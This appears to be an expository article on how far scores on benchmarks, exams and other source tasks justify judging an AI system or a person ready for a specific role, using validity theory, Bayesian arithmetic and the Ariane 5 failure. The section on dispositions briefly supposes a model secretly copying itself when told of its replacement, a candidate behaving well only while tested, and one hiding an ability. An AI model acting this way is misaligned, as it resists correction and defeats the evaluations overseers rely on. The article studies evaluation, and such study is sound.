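# Reasoning from performance on unrelated tasks to readiness for a specific deployment

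## The inference and the terms needed to judge it

People often judge whether a person or a machine is fit for a job by how they did on a different task. Universities admit students based on exam results, employers hire based on aptitude tests, and authorities license new drivers after a short drive with an examiner. Such judgments can also count against a candidate, as when an employer rejects an application over a spelling mistake. Psychologists have developed theories about when these judgments are sound, mostly for school and employment tests, and researchers who evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to use them.

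Two arguments of this kind are common in discussions of chatbots, which run on large language models. These models are programs that learn to produce text from vast amounts of it. One argument is that a model that passes the exams doctors pass can advise patients. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, found that ChatGPT performed at or near the pass mark on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and suggested that such models might help with teaching and perhaps with clinical decisions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, note that models now score almost perfectly on exams like this.

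The other argument starts from a chatbot's mistake on a simple question. In *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, Metz (2026) describes how Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told various chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. They told him to walk. One could easily conclude from this that nobody should trust a chatbot with anything serious.

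The conclusions are opposed but the arguments have the same form. Each begins with performance on a *source task*, the task on which somebody observed the performance. Each ends with a verdict on a *target role*, the specific job or deployment at issue. The verdict concerns *readiness*, which means good enough performance in the target role, under its real conditions, at the level of reliability the role requires. In between sits a linking assumption, which usually goes unspoken. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write the form as

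$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M$ is the measurement, $A$ the assumptions and $I$ the inference. For the exam, $A$ is something like "whoever can answer these questions can also get the relevant facts out of a worried patient and give advice the patient will follow". For the repair shop, it is "a system that misses something this obvious will miss obvious things in any job". One and the same chatbot could supply both premises. At least one of the linking assumptions would then have to be false, because advising patients is a serious job.

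Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a comparison from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, who likened the steps of such an argument to the spans of a bridge. One failed step can bring down the inference, however solid the rest are. Most disputes about readiness are over one of these steps, since people who reject the conclusion seldom dispute the exam score. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, reduces the check to three questions: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and do the two match?

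### Four versions of the inference

The inference may start from success or failure on the source task. Its conclusion may be about ability, which is what a person or system can do, or disposition, which is how it tends to behave. These two distinctions give four versions of the inference.

| | Conclusion about ability | Conclusion about disposition |
|---|---|---|
| **Success** | It passed the exam, so it can do the job. | It behaved honestly in testing, so it will be honest at work. |
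| **Failure** | It got an easy question wrong, so it cannot do the job. | It lied in a test, so it will lie at work. |

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define the two kinds of conclusion. A model has a capability if it would usually succeed when it tried. Its propensities (their word for dispositions) are its behavioural tendencies. For example, a model may know how to instruct someone in making a bioweapon and still refuse to do it.

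A long run of right answers is hard to produce by luck, so success on an exam is decent evidence of an ability to answer questions like those. To infer readiness for a job, one must also assume that the answers came from that ability rather than from having seen the questions before, and that the candidate has everything else the job requires. A failure is harder to interpret. Able people misread questions and have bad days, and a candidate can fail because of a habit as well as ignorance. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about age or gender. It produces poor rosters, although it could produce the best ones when those factors are absent. To infer unfitness from a failure, one must assume both that the candidate lacked an ability and that the target role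 depends on it.

The social psychologist Glenn Reeder argued that a success is a better guide to ability than a failure, but a cruel act is a better guide to character than a kind one. Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017) explain his reasoning in *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*. Competent people sometimes fail, but incompetent people rarely succeed at something difficult. Unkind people often behave kindly, but kind people should seldom do something cruel. In *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov attribute both patterns to people giving more weight to behaviour they believe to be rare. Whether people actually judge this way is less settled, as Jørgensen and colleagues found neither imbalance when they showed students a series of acts by fictional neighbours.

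Reeder's argument depends on how often the competent and the incompetent succeed. Those frequencies come from experience with people and may not hold for machines. If a model's training data included the exam questions, it can pass without being competent, so its success is weaker evidence of competence than a medical student's would be. A model that solves hard problems may also fail easy ones more often than any person of similar skill, which would make a single failure weaker evidence of incompetence.

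Conclusions about disposition need an extra step, because conduct depends on the situation. A candidate who knows about a test can behave well until it ends, but can't fake an ability in the same way. A candidate can hide an ability, however, which is another reason to interpret failures with care. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young examine safety tests that describe a scenario in a few lines and ask the model what it would do. To predict conduct at work from the answer, an evaluator must assume that the model will act as it answered once software gives it tools and lets it act, and that the model's behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. Their example is a model that learns it will be replaced. The questionnaire states the facts in a short prompt and asks whether the model would secretly copy itself, whereas in deployment the same news takes up a few lines of an office email,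 among lunch plans, gossip and a fire safety policy. They call their case against the first assumption preliminary and consider the question open and empirical.

There is a mathematical difference as well. Test theorists commonly model the chance of success on a task as

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the candidate's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ the sharpness of the change from likely failure to likely success, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. More ability always helps. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a disposition can be too strong or too weak, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

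$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lowest and highest strengths the task tolerates, and $A$ scales the peak to 1. For example, in a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500, the second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A reckless chooser takes the 1% chance of $500 and a timid one takes the certain $10, so both choose wrongly. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the one for ability.

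"More is better" is therefore a safe rule for carrying ability from one task to another, but not for disposition. The caution that suits a fraud investigator could be disastrous in an ambulance dispatcher. Still, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that tendencies they estimated on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back, and that tendencies and abilities together predicted it better than either alone. They made their purpose-built questions easy so that lack of ability would not affect the results, but few real jobs are that easy.

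### How far the source task is from the target role

An olympiad medal in mathematics is fair evidence that the winner can do textbook algebra, but much weaker evidence that they have sound judgment in general. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) use an example like this to illustrate their main rule, that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. It helps to distinguish four degrees of this distance.

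The shortest step is to the same task under new conditions, and even this can go wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of ImageNet, a benchmark on which programs name the object in a photograph. When other researchers built a fresh set of photographs, copying the original method of collection as closely as they could, programs did about 11% to 14% worse on it, although their ranking stayed the same. The old scores were still a good guide for choosing between programs, but not for judging readiness, which depends on the level of performance. Driving raises the same problem. A regulator or company approves an automated vehicle for an *operating domain*, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it may drive. A good record on dry city streets is evidence about the same task on an icy motorway, but the conditions have changed.

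When a task tests one component of a role, failure is strong evidence of unfitness if the job cannot do without that component, but success leaves the other components untested. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives a hypothetical legal example. A model answers 90% of questions about supplied texts correctly, and lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in memos drafted by a research tool. But the tool also misses a decisive precedent in one out of five requests, and the lawyers' procedure doesn't include a search for missing precedents. A fifth of the finished memos are therefore defective because of omissions that neither figure measures.

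A source task is *related* when it is not part of the job but plausibly draws on some of the same abilities. Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A high score supports a claim about further questions of the same type fairly directly. A claim about science questions in general needs evidence that GPQA scores predict performance on them. A claim about medical diagnosis needs still more evidence, because diagnosis may rest on a different kind of reasoning and its connection to answering GPQA questions has to be shown.

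In people, even performance on an *unrelated task* can be informative. Those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a *general factor* is a single underlying ability that statistically accounts for much of this shared variation. If a group has a strong general factor, a person's vocabulary score is some evidence of how well they would learn to repair radios. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined "jagged intelligence" in 2024 to contrast machines with people. Metz reports his observation that human abilities are highly correlated and grow together from birth to adulthood, while language models do some things extremely well and fail badly at others. *Jaggedness* is this unevenness in a system's abilities compared with the usual human pattern, so that it excels at some hard tasks and fails some easy ones. The more jagged a system is, the weaker the evidence from an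 unrelated task, whether the system passed or failed it.

A task's name is a poor guide to how closely the task resembles a role. Reynolds warns that a phrase such as "legal tasks" can cover a benchmark and a law firm's workload that have little in common, and proposes comparing them on five points: the object under test, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. The medical exam and the advice service differ on all five. The exam tests a bare model on questions that include a complete written history, and the outcome is a marked answer. The service is a finished product that handles whatever patients bring, working from a partial account, and the outcome is what the patient then does. The service may also run for years on successive versions of the model.

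Distance between tasks also matters for training. *Transfer* is a change in performance on one task caused by training on another, and it is called "far" when the tasks have little in common. An inference about readiness does not require transfer, because two abilities may be correlated in a population even if practising one does not improve the other. A test of the first is then still evidence of the second.

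### Correlation, base rates and validity

A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1 they have a perfect linear relationship, at 0 they have no linear relationship, and below 0 one tends to fall as the other rises. The *validity coefficient* is the correlation between scores on a source task and later performance in the target role. Like a ranking, it doesn't show whether any candidate performs well enough for the role. If every candidate's job score were 30 points lower, the coefficient would be the same, but there might be nobody who was ready.

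The coefficient can also be too low because of *range restriction*, the weakening of a correlation when only people or systems within a narrow band of scores are observed in the role. A hospital, for example, employs only doctors who passed their exams, so it never sees how the lowest scorers would perform. A weak correlation between exam scores and performance among its doctors therefore does not show that the exam is useless for screening applicants.

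The *base rate* is the share of all candidates who are ready, whatever their test results. Suppose a test passes 80% of ready candidates and 20% of unready ones. If 50 of 100 candidates are ready, 40 of them pass along with 10 of the others, so a candidate who passes has an 80% chance of being ready. If only 10 of the 100 are ready, 8 of them pass along with 18 of the others, so a candidate who passes the same test has a 31% chance of being ready.

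*Construct validity* is how well a test measures its intended construct, an abstract quality such as clinical reasoning that nobody can observe directly. *Criterion validity* is how well test scores correlate with an observable outcome that matters, such as the share of patients who get the right treatment. Theorists disagree about how the two relate. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called the traditional division fragmented and argued for one broad concept of construct validity that also covers the social consequences of using a test. Salaudeen and colleagues keep the kinds apart, arguing that a score that reliably predicts an outcome is useful even if nobody can say what ability it reflects. That seems right for a stable job with plenty of past records. When the job or the candidates change, the old correlation may no longer hold, and the main way to tell whether it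 will is to understand why it held before. Both sides can accept Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 statement, quoted by Salaudeen and colleagues, that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

AI benchmarks have had little checking of either kind. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that only about half of the articles presenting them discussed validity and that nearly all had at least one weakness. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that, in some cases, scores correlated more strongly between benchmarks that shared a format than between benchmarks meant to measure the same concept.

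### Why people rely on indirect evidence

Salaudeen and colleagues say that trying the candidate in the job is ideal but often impossible. Trials can take too long. If the acceptable rate of serious errors is one in 10,000 cases, an evaluator needs about 30,000 independent cases in a row without a serious error to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. Trials also cost money, and in some roles the errors they are meant to reveal would injure people. Some roles cannot be tried out in advance at all, such as a weapon's use in a future war or a new surgeon's next thirty years of practice. An exam result, by contrast, is cheap and already available.

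Where a direct trial is feasible, it can make the longer inference unnecessary, which Reynolds calls replacement. A law firm can run a research tool on a sample of its own requests and count the defects in the memos after its lawyers have reviewed them. It can then decide whether to use the tool for such requests without settling whether the underlying model is good at legal reasoning in general. The firm can accept the risk of the trial because a lawyer reads every memo before it leaves the firm, whereas an automated car making an emergency stop has no such check. The trial covers only one version of the tool over one period, so a new version needs either a new trial or an argument that the old result still applies.

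## What must be true for one task to tell us about another

The obvious way to check the assumptions that link a source task to a target role is to write them down. Michael Kane developed a method for this in educational testing. The assessor states what they want to conclude from a score, lists the steps from the score to that conclusion, and looks for evidence for and against each step. *Validation of educational assessments*, a primer on such methods, explains the steps Kane usually distinguishes. The assessor takes a mark to reflect how well someone did on a question, several marks together to reflect how well they perform in the test setting, and performance in the test setting to reflect how well they would perform in real life. Finally, the assessor treats real-life performance as a sound basis for a decision.

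According to *The interpretation-use argument*, Kane meant these steps "as examples and not as a checklist", so a judgment about readiness can have its own list. Four claims cover most of it:

1. **Score.** The score correctly records how well the candidate did on the source task.
2. **Ability.** The candidate did well because of an ability that would show again on similar tasks.
3. **Role.** The target role depends on that ability, and the candidate has whatever else the role needs.
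4. **Real conditions.** The candidate will do as well outside the test, as reliably as the role requires.

Any of the four can be false when the others are true. *Threats to the Valid Use of Assessments* (Crooks, Kane and Cohen, 1996) divides the chain from test to consequences into eight links and describes ways each can fail. Its examples come from schools, but most have a counterpart in tests of machines.

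Scores can understate or overstate ability. A pupil may do badly on a mathematics test because they couldn't read the instructions, and another may do well because someone coached them on the actual questions. AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to carry out tasks for a user, can also get marks they haven't earned. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a check of ten popular agent benchmarks in which a program that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. This can happen when the right outcome is to leave a booking unchanged. Marking rules can also distort scores. The ImageNet contest allowed a program five guesses per photograph. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that, for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a program could get full marks by guessing "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan", while one that guessed the two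 other sizes of schnauzer and some things one sees in a street would get none.

A claim about ability generalizes from a handful of tasks to all tasks like them. Crooks and colleagues mention an experiment in which pupils investigated how well paper towels absorb water, which surroundings sow bugs prefer, and which electrical components were hidden in some boxes. The correlations between results on the three tasks were fairly low, so a pupil's result with the paper towels was weak evidence about their work with the sow bugs. A teacher who wrote "good at science" based on the paper towel result would be claiming much more than it supported.

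The claim about the role extends further, from tasks like those in the test to everything the job involves. Adding more questions of the same type does not help justify that step. If the test's designers left out whole parts of the job, the questions are a biased sample of it, even if they fairly represent all the questions the designers might have written. Crooks and colleagues add that the risk is greatest when performance on the included parts correlates weakly with performance on the missing ones.

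Test conditions such as time limits and multiple-choice answers may affect a result but be absent from the job. Tests of customer-service agents often use a language model to play the customer. Caban describes a study that compared these simulated shoppers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the shopper. The simulations also underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

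Strengthening one link in the inference can weaken another. If examiners standardise a test's timing, format and marking, a candidate's score varies less from one sitting to the next, which supports the claim about ability. But the test then covers a narrower set of conditions, so it is harder to infer from that ability how the candidate will do the job. Evaluators of AI face the same trade-off when they replace an open-ended task with one that a program can mark.

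How much the chain has to support depends on the decision. Crooks and colleagues consider a college that uses a test to admit students. If the college has far more applicants than places, it only needs to know that scores correlate substantially with later performance, because it will fill its places from the top of the list. If it can take everyone who is good enough, it must also justify its pass mark by finding out how many of the students it admits will fail and how many of those it rejects would have succeeded. Judgments about readiness are usually like the second case.

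Crooks and colleagues hold that making some links very strong gains nothing unless the weakest can be strengthened too. Caban instead multiplies the shares of valid signal that each link retains. If an evaluation loses 30% of the valid signal in its choice of tasks, 20% of the rest through simulated users and 25% of what then remains through faulty marking, it retains at most 42%. Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, and it isn't clear how anyone would measure "valid signal" in general. For correlations, the rule is exact if the score is connected to performance in the role only through a series of intermediate quantities and each relationship is linear. The correlation between the two ends is then the product of the correlations along the way, so three links of 0.8 give 0.51. When links multiply, the whole can be no stronger than the weakest link, but improving any other link still helps,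 though hardly at all if the weakest is close to zero.

### Why a result should carry over

The chain shows where the inference from test to role can fail, but it doesn't explain what would make that inference sound. Philosophers and statisticians have studied this question in other settings, such as whether a substance that causes cancer in rats also causes it in people. Their general answer is that a result carries over when the mechanism that produced it also operates in the new setting.

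Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that most writing on the subject consists of "threats", meaning reasons why a result might not carry over. They have an unflattering explanation. Anyone who lists threats looks prudent, while anyone who states the assumptions under which a result *would* carry over invites others to attack them. They set out to supply those assumptions, which they call "licenses to transport". In their models a mechanism is a function such as

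$$y = f(x, u),$$

where $y$ could be the quality of a candidate's work, $x$ the kind of case and $u$ everything else that affects the outcome. The function is assumed to stay the same unless someone intervenes on it. If the test and the job differ only in how often each kind of case comes up, an evaluator can measure performance on each kind in the test and reweight the results by their frequency in the job. If $f$ is different in the job, reweighting gives the wrong answer.

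The philosopher Nancy Cartwright has stressed that a mechanism also needs the right surroundings to work. She and Jeremy Hardie discuss a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that advised mothers on feeding their children and had good results. A similar programme in Bangladesh achieved little, partly because husbands did the shopping and mothers-in-law decided how to share out the food. The mothers in Bangladesh may have learned just as much. Similarly, a program that reads X-rays accurately will not help patients in a clinic where nobody looks at its reports until the following week.

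Checking that the mechanism and its surroundings are the same in the new place risks circular reasoning, according to the philosopher Daniel Steel, whose book Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. Showing that rats are a good model for humans seems to require knowing how a substance affects humans, and anyone who knew that would not need the rats. *Models and mechanisms* adds that an account of extrapolation has to explain how it can be justified even when the model and the target differ in ways that matter, because a rule that required them to match would allow almost no extrapolation.

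Steel's solution is to break the process into stages and compare only those where a difference is likely and would change the conclusion. The main example is aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice, and an experiment on people would be unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three, though faster in mice. In the second phase, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while rats and humans did not. The researchers could conclude that the rat was the better guide to humans without tracing the whole course of the disease in a person.

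General resemblance would have been useless here, since a mouse is much more like a rat than a person is. We can apply the same method to jobs. An airline that wants a chatbot to handle complaints can't observe next year's complaints, but it can take old ones and check whether the chatbot finds the right booking, picks the right fare rule and works out the right refund. If the exam the chatbot did so well on supplied the fare rule with each question, picking the rule is the stage to check first.

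Steel also warns that an intervention can change the system it acts on. In one Malaysian village, a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first everyone gained. But two crops meant harvesting quickly, so landowners rented combine harvesters and hired fewer labourers, whose wages fell. A role can change in a similar way after someone fills it. Lawyers who read every memo during a trial of a research tool may start skimming them after six months without a mistake, and the tool then works under conditions the trial did not include.

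### A shared ability

The value of a pass or a failure depends on how the source task is connected to the role. In the simplest model, both draw on a single ability $\theta$, and each also depends on things that have nothing to do with the other:

$$X = \lambda_X\theta + \varepsilon_X, \qquad Y = \lambda_Y\theta + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Here $X$ is the score on the source task, $Y$ is performance in the role, the two $\lambda$s measure how strongly each depends on the ability $\theta$, and the two $\varepsilon$s are independent remainders. If $X$, $Y$ and $\theta$ all have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is $r = \lambda_X\lambda_Y$. An excellent test of an ability can therefore predict performance poorly in a job that barely uses it. With $\lambda_X = 0.95$ and $\lambda_Y = 0.3$, the correlation is only 0.285.

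Suppose that everything follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A candidate who is above the median on the source task is then above the median in the role with probability

$$P(Y > 0 \mid X > 0) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

The formula comes from geometry. $Y$ equals $rX$ plus an independent remainder. Plotting $X$ against that remainder, with both scaled to the same spread, gives a round cloud of candidates. Those above the median on the source task fill one half of the cloud, and those above the median in the role fill a half whose dividing line is tilted relative to the first. The two halves overlap in a wedge of 90° plus $\arcsin r$, and the probability is that angle divided by 180°.

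| Correlation $r$ | Chance of being above the median in the role, for someone above the median on the source task | The same chance for someone 2 standard deviations above average on the source task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 86% | over 99% |

A correlation of 0.3 thus improves on a coin toss by only 10 percentage points. That can still be worth a lot to an employer who hires thousands of people, because small improvements add up over many decisions, but it's weak evidence about a single candidate. An extreme score is better evidence, as the last column shows. Real correlations differ from one pair of tasks to another, and researchers have to measure them separately in people and in AI systems.

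A candidate can also be above the median and still not be ready. Suppose only the top 10% of candidates would perform well enough in the role. With a correlation of 0.5, a candidate who scores 2 standard deviations above average on the source task, roughly the top 2%, has a 37% chance of being good enough. That is nearly four times the chance of a candidate picked at random, but the candidate is still probably not ready.

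In this model, failure (performing below the median) counts against a candidate exactly as much as success (performing above it) counts in their favour. People who treat one failure as decisive but dismiss a success, or the reverse, must be assuming a different connection between the tasks.

### A required component

Some source tasks test an ability the role requires. A court interpreter has to understand both languages, so someone who can't follow a simple conversation in Portuguese can't interpret from Portuguese, however well they know the law.

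Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a failure should count:

$$P(\text{fit} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{fit})\,P(\text{fit})}{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{fit})\,P(\text{fit}) + P(\text{fail} \mid \text{unfit})\,P(\text{unfit})}.$$

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being fit for the role before anyone tests it. If fit systems fail the source task 30% of the time and unfit ones 40%, a failure lowers the chance of fitness only slightly, to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.40), or 43%. If fit systems fail only 2% of the time and unfit ones still fail 40% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.40), or about 5%. Unfit systems fail equally often in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how often fit systems fail.

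A pass on the stricter task is much weaker evidence, because most unfit candidates have the required component but lack something else. Fit systems pass 98% of the time and unfit ones 60%, so a pass raises the chance of fitness only from 50% to 62%. Someone applying to be a court interpreter, for example, may speak perfect Portuguese but work too slowly for a courtroom or habitually improve the witness's answers.

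When few candidates fail a test, passing it can raise the estimate only a little, even if failing lowers it a lot. This is because the updated probability, averaged over the possible results, must equal the starting probability. Otherwise, one could revise the estimate without testing anybody. In this example, 21% of candidates fail, and their probability drops from 50% to about 5%. To keep the average at 50%, the probability for the 79% who pass can rise only to 62%.

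People who argue over a chatbot's silly mistake are therefore often disagreeing about how often systems that are fit for the job make such mistakes, which neither side has measured. Someone who hears that a chatbot recommended walking to the repair shop without the car may be thinking of a human assistant. Few competent human assistants would say that, so the 2% figure seems about right. But if competent chatbots turn out to fail such questions 30% of the time, the mistake is barely evidence that a chatbot is unfit. Settling the matter would require putting the question to a set of systems whose performance in the job is already known.

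The conclusion also depends on other evidence about the system. A system that had a 90% chance of being fit before it failed the stricter task has a 31% chance afterwards. Weak evidence can also add up. On the task that fit systems fail 30% of the time, ten failures in a row would lower a 50% chance to about 5%, as would one failure on the stricter task. This holds only if the ten failures are independent once we know whether the system is fit. Asking a chatbot the same question ten times is closer to a single trial, because whatever caused the first wrong answer is likely to cause the others.

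### A different mix of tasks

A system can have the same abilities in testing and in use and still do much worse in use, because difficult tasks come up more often. Gans (2026) models this in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research about organisations that choose AI systems by their benchmark scores. Each organisation's mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's, so if a system is better at some tasks than others, its score can differ from its performance in use.

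Take a system that makes errors on 1% of routine requests and 20% of unusual ones. On a benchmark with 90% routine requests and 10% unusual ones, its error rate is

$$0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 2.9\%.$$

In an office where 40% of requests are routine and 60% unusual, it is

$$0.4 \times 1\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 12.4\%.$$

The office sees more than four times as many errors as the benchmark would suggest, although the benchmark measured everything correctly. In general, if task $i$ has error rate $e_i$, makes up a share $b_i$ of the benchmark and a share $d_i$ of the actual work, the gap is

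$$\sum_i (d_i - b_i)\,e_i.$$

If a system handles every task equally well, there is no gap between its losses on the benchmark and in deployment, whatever the mix of tasks. Gans finds that losses in deployment exceed losses on the benchmark exactly when an organisation's most-used tasks are the ones the system handles worst. "Most-used" here has to mean used more than in the benchmark. If 70% of an office's requests are routine, most of its work is still routine, but the system's error rate there would be 6.7%, more than double its rate on the benchmark. Losses can also be lower in deployment than on the benchmark. At 99% routine requests, the error rate falls to about 1.2%, and an organisation that rejected the system because of its benchmark score would be making a mistake.

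Gans recommends that providers publish results for each category of task so that organisations can reweight them. The model also covers whether an organisation should audit its own mix of tasks before committing to a system. Pearl and Bareinboim's approach can justify this kind of reweighting, on the same condition that the error rate within each category is the same on the benchmark and in the organisation. If the office's unusual requests are stranger than the benchmark's, 20% is the wrong figure to reweight.

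Finer categories help, but unevenness may persist at any scale. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) represents the truth as a rough, wandering line. The system has the correct values at scattered points on the line and fills in the rest, so it is least reliable in the middle of a wide gap. Users land in wide gaps more often than in narrow ones because wide gaps take up more of the line. For example, if a line has two gaps, one 2 units wide and the other 8, the average gap is 5 units wide. But a user at a random point has an 80% chance of being in the wider gap, so the gap a user lands in averages 6.8 units.

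In this model, a larger system knows more points, so it is better on average but still uneven. Warnings about uncertainty help, because a user who can tell how unsure the system is about a particular request can gain from using it even in a field where someone without that information should not use it. We then need to check that the warnings are accurate on the tasks the job involves.

### From many systems to one

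All of these calculations use figures for a group, such as a correlation or a failure rate, to judge one candidate. Even when the figures are right for the group, they may be wrong for the candidate.

Fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But a typist who speeds up makes more errors. A correlation across people therefore doesn't show what happens when one person changes. The same could be true of AI systems. Scores in programming and translation may rise together across many models because the companies with the most money improve both. Even so, training one model further on programming wouldn't necessarily improve its translations, and might make them worse.

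Prediction for one candidate is also less precise than a high correlation suggests. Once the source score is known, the remaining spread in role performance is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ of the original, which is 87% for a correlation of 0.5 and still 44% for 0.9. With a correlation of 0.9 across systems, a buyer could rank a large group of them with some confidence, but individual systems could still perform far from what their scores predict.

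The formulas also apply only if the candidate belongs to the group that supplied the figures. A correlation between vocabulary and mechanical skill in people reflects how they grow up, including their health, their schooling and the years they have had to learn both. A language model doesn't grow up this way, so the human correlation is no evidence about it unless someone shows that a similar cause operates in its training. Inferring from language models to people is no safer. Trott notes that cognitive scientists often discuss using language models to study human thought, but say much less about which conclusions they can reliably draw from such studies.

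### What a clean record proves

A long run of trials without a failure avoids some of these problems, because the evidence comes from the candidate itself. It has a limit of its own. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that such a record cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

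$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3%, and a thousand rule out rates above about 0.3%. These figures are upper limits, not estimates, because a system that fails once in 50,000 trials would very probably get through a thousand without failing, just as a perfect system would. One failure in $n$ trials raises the limit to about $4.7/n$, so showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials if there is one failure, instead of 30,000 if there are none. For the same reason, proving road safety from miles driven takes a very large number of miles.

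The rule holds only for trials of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka state the conditions for generalising from a benchmark: the test cases must be independent of the model, drawn independently from one population, and sufficiently numerous. Developers break the first condition when they adjust a system until it passes a fixed set of trials. A thousand runs of one simulated scenario break the second, because they may provide little more evidence than one trial. If the job's cases come from a different population, the ceiling does not apply to the job.

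A large total can also hide how few trials were relevant. Suppose a system completes 10,000 trials without a failure, but only 10 of them involved unusual requests. The record limits the system's overall failure rate on that mix to 0.03%. For unusual requests, the 10 trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26%. If no trials had involved unusual requests, the record would set no limit on the failure rate for them.

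### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, it swerved off course, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 5 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the failure back to a unit that measured the rocket's position and movement in space. The unit's design, especially its software, was practically the same as on the older Ariane 4.

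Part of that software aligned the unit's sensors before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds, because on Ariane 4 this had made it possible to restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and did not need the feature. The board presumed that the engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

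While running, the software calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit format that can't hold numbers above 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4 early in its flight, so the value became too large and the conversion failed. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit, running the same software on the same data, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then interpreted an error message from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

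The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they reasoned that the values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this, and the project partners had jointly agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. Engineers tested the unit under harsher environmental stresses than they expected on Ariane 5, but never with the new rocket's flight path. In full simulations of the flight, software models replaced the two units. The board considered the reasons for this technically valid, but saw a "definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

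Ariane 4's record was real evidence about the software, and Ariane 5 carried that software almost unchanged. But on Ariane 5 the software had to handle a different range of values. Ariane 4 had never flown at the new rocket's horizontal speeds, so its record set no limit on how often the software would fail at those speeds. The duplicate unit added no evidence either, because it protected against random hardware faults and this was a design error. The board concluded that a ground test using simulated signals based on Ariane 5's predicted flight would have exposed the problem.

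## Do test scores and past conduct predict job performance in people?

Employers have used tests to choose staff for more than a century, and psychologists have compared many of the scores with how well people did the job. Personnel selection therefore has the longest record of using performance on one task to judge fitness for a particular role. In a typical study, a psychologist tests several dozen people in one job, asks their supervisors to rate their work, and calculates the correlation between scores and ratings.

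### Why studies of the same test disagreed

For decades, studies of employment tests seemed to contradict each other. A test could predict performance well among clerks at one company and hardly at all among clerks at another. Many psychologists concluded that a test's validity was *situationally specific*, meaning that it depended on features of each job and workplace too subtle for a job description to capture. On this view, an employer had to validate a test on site before relying on it.

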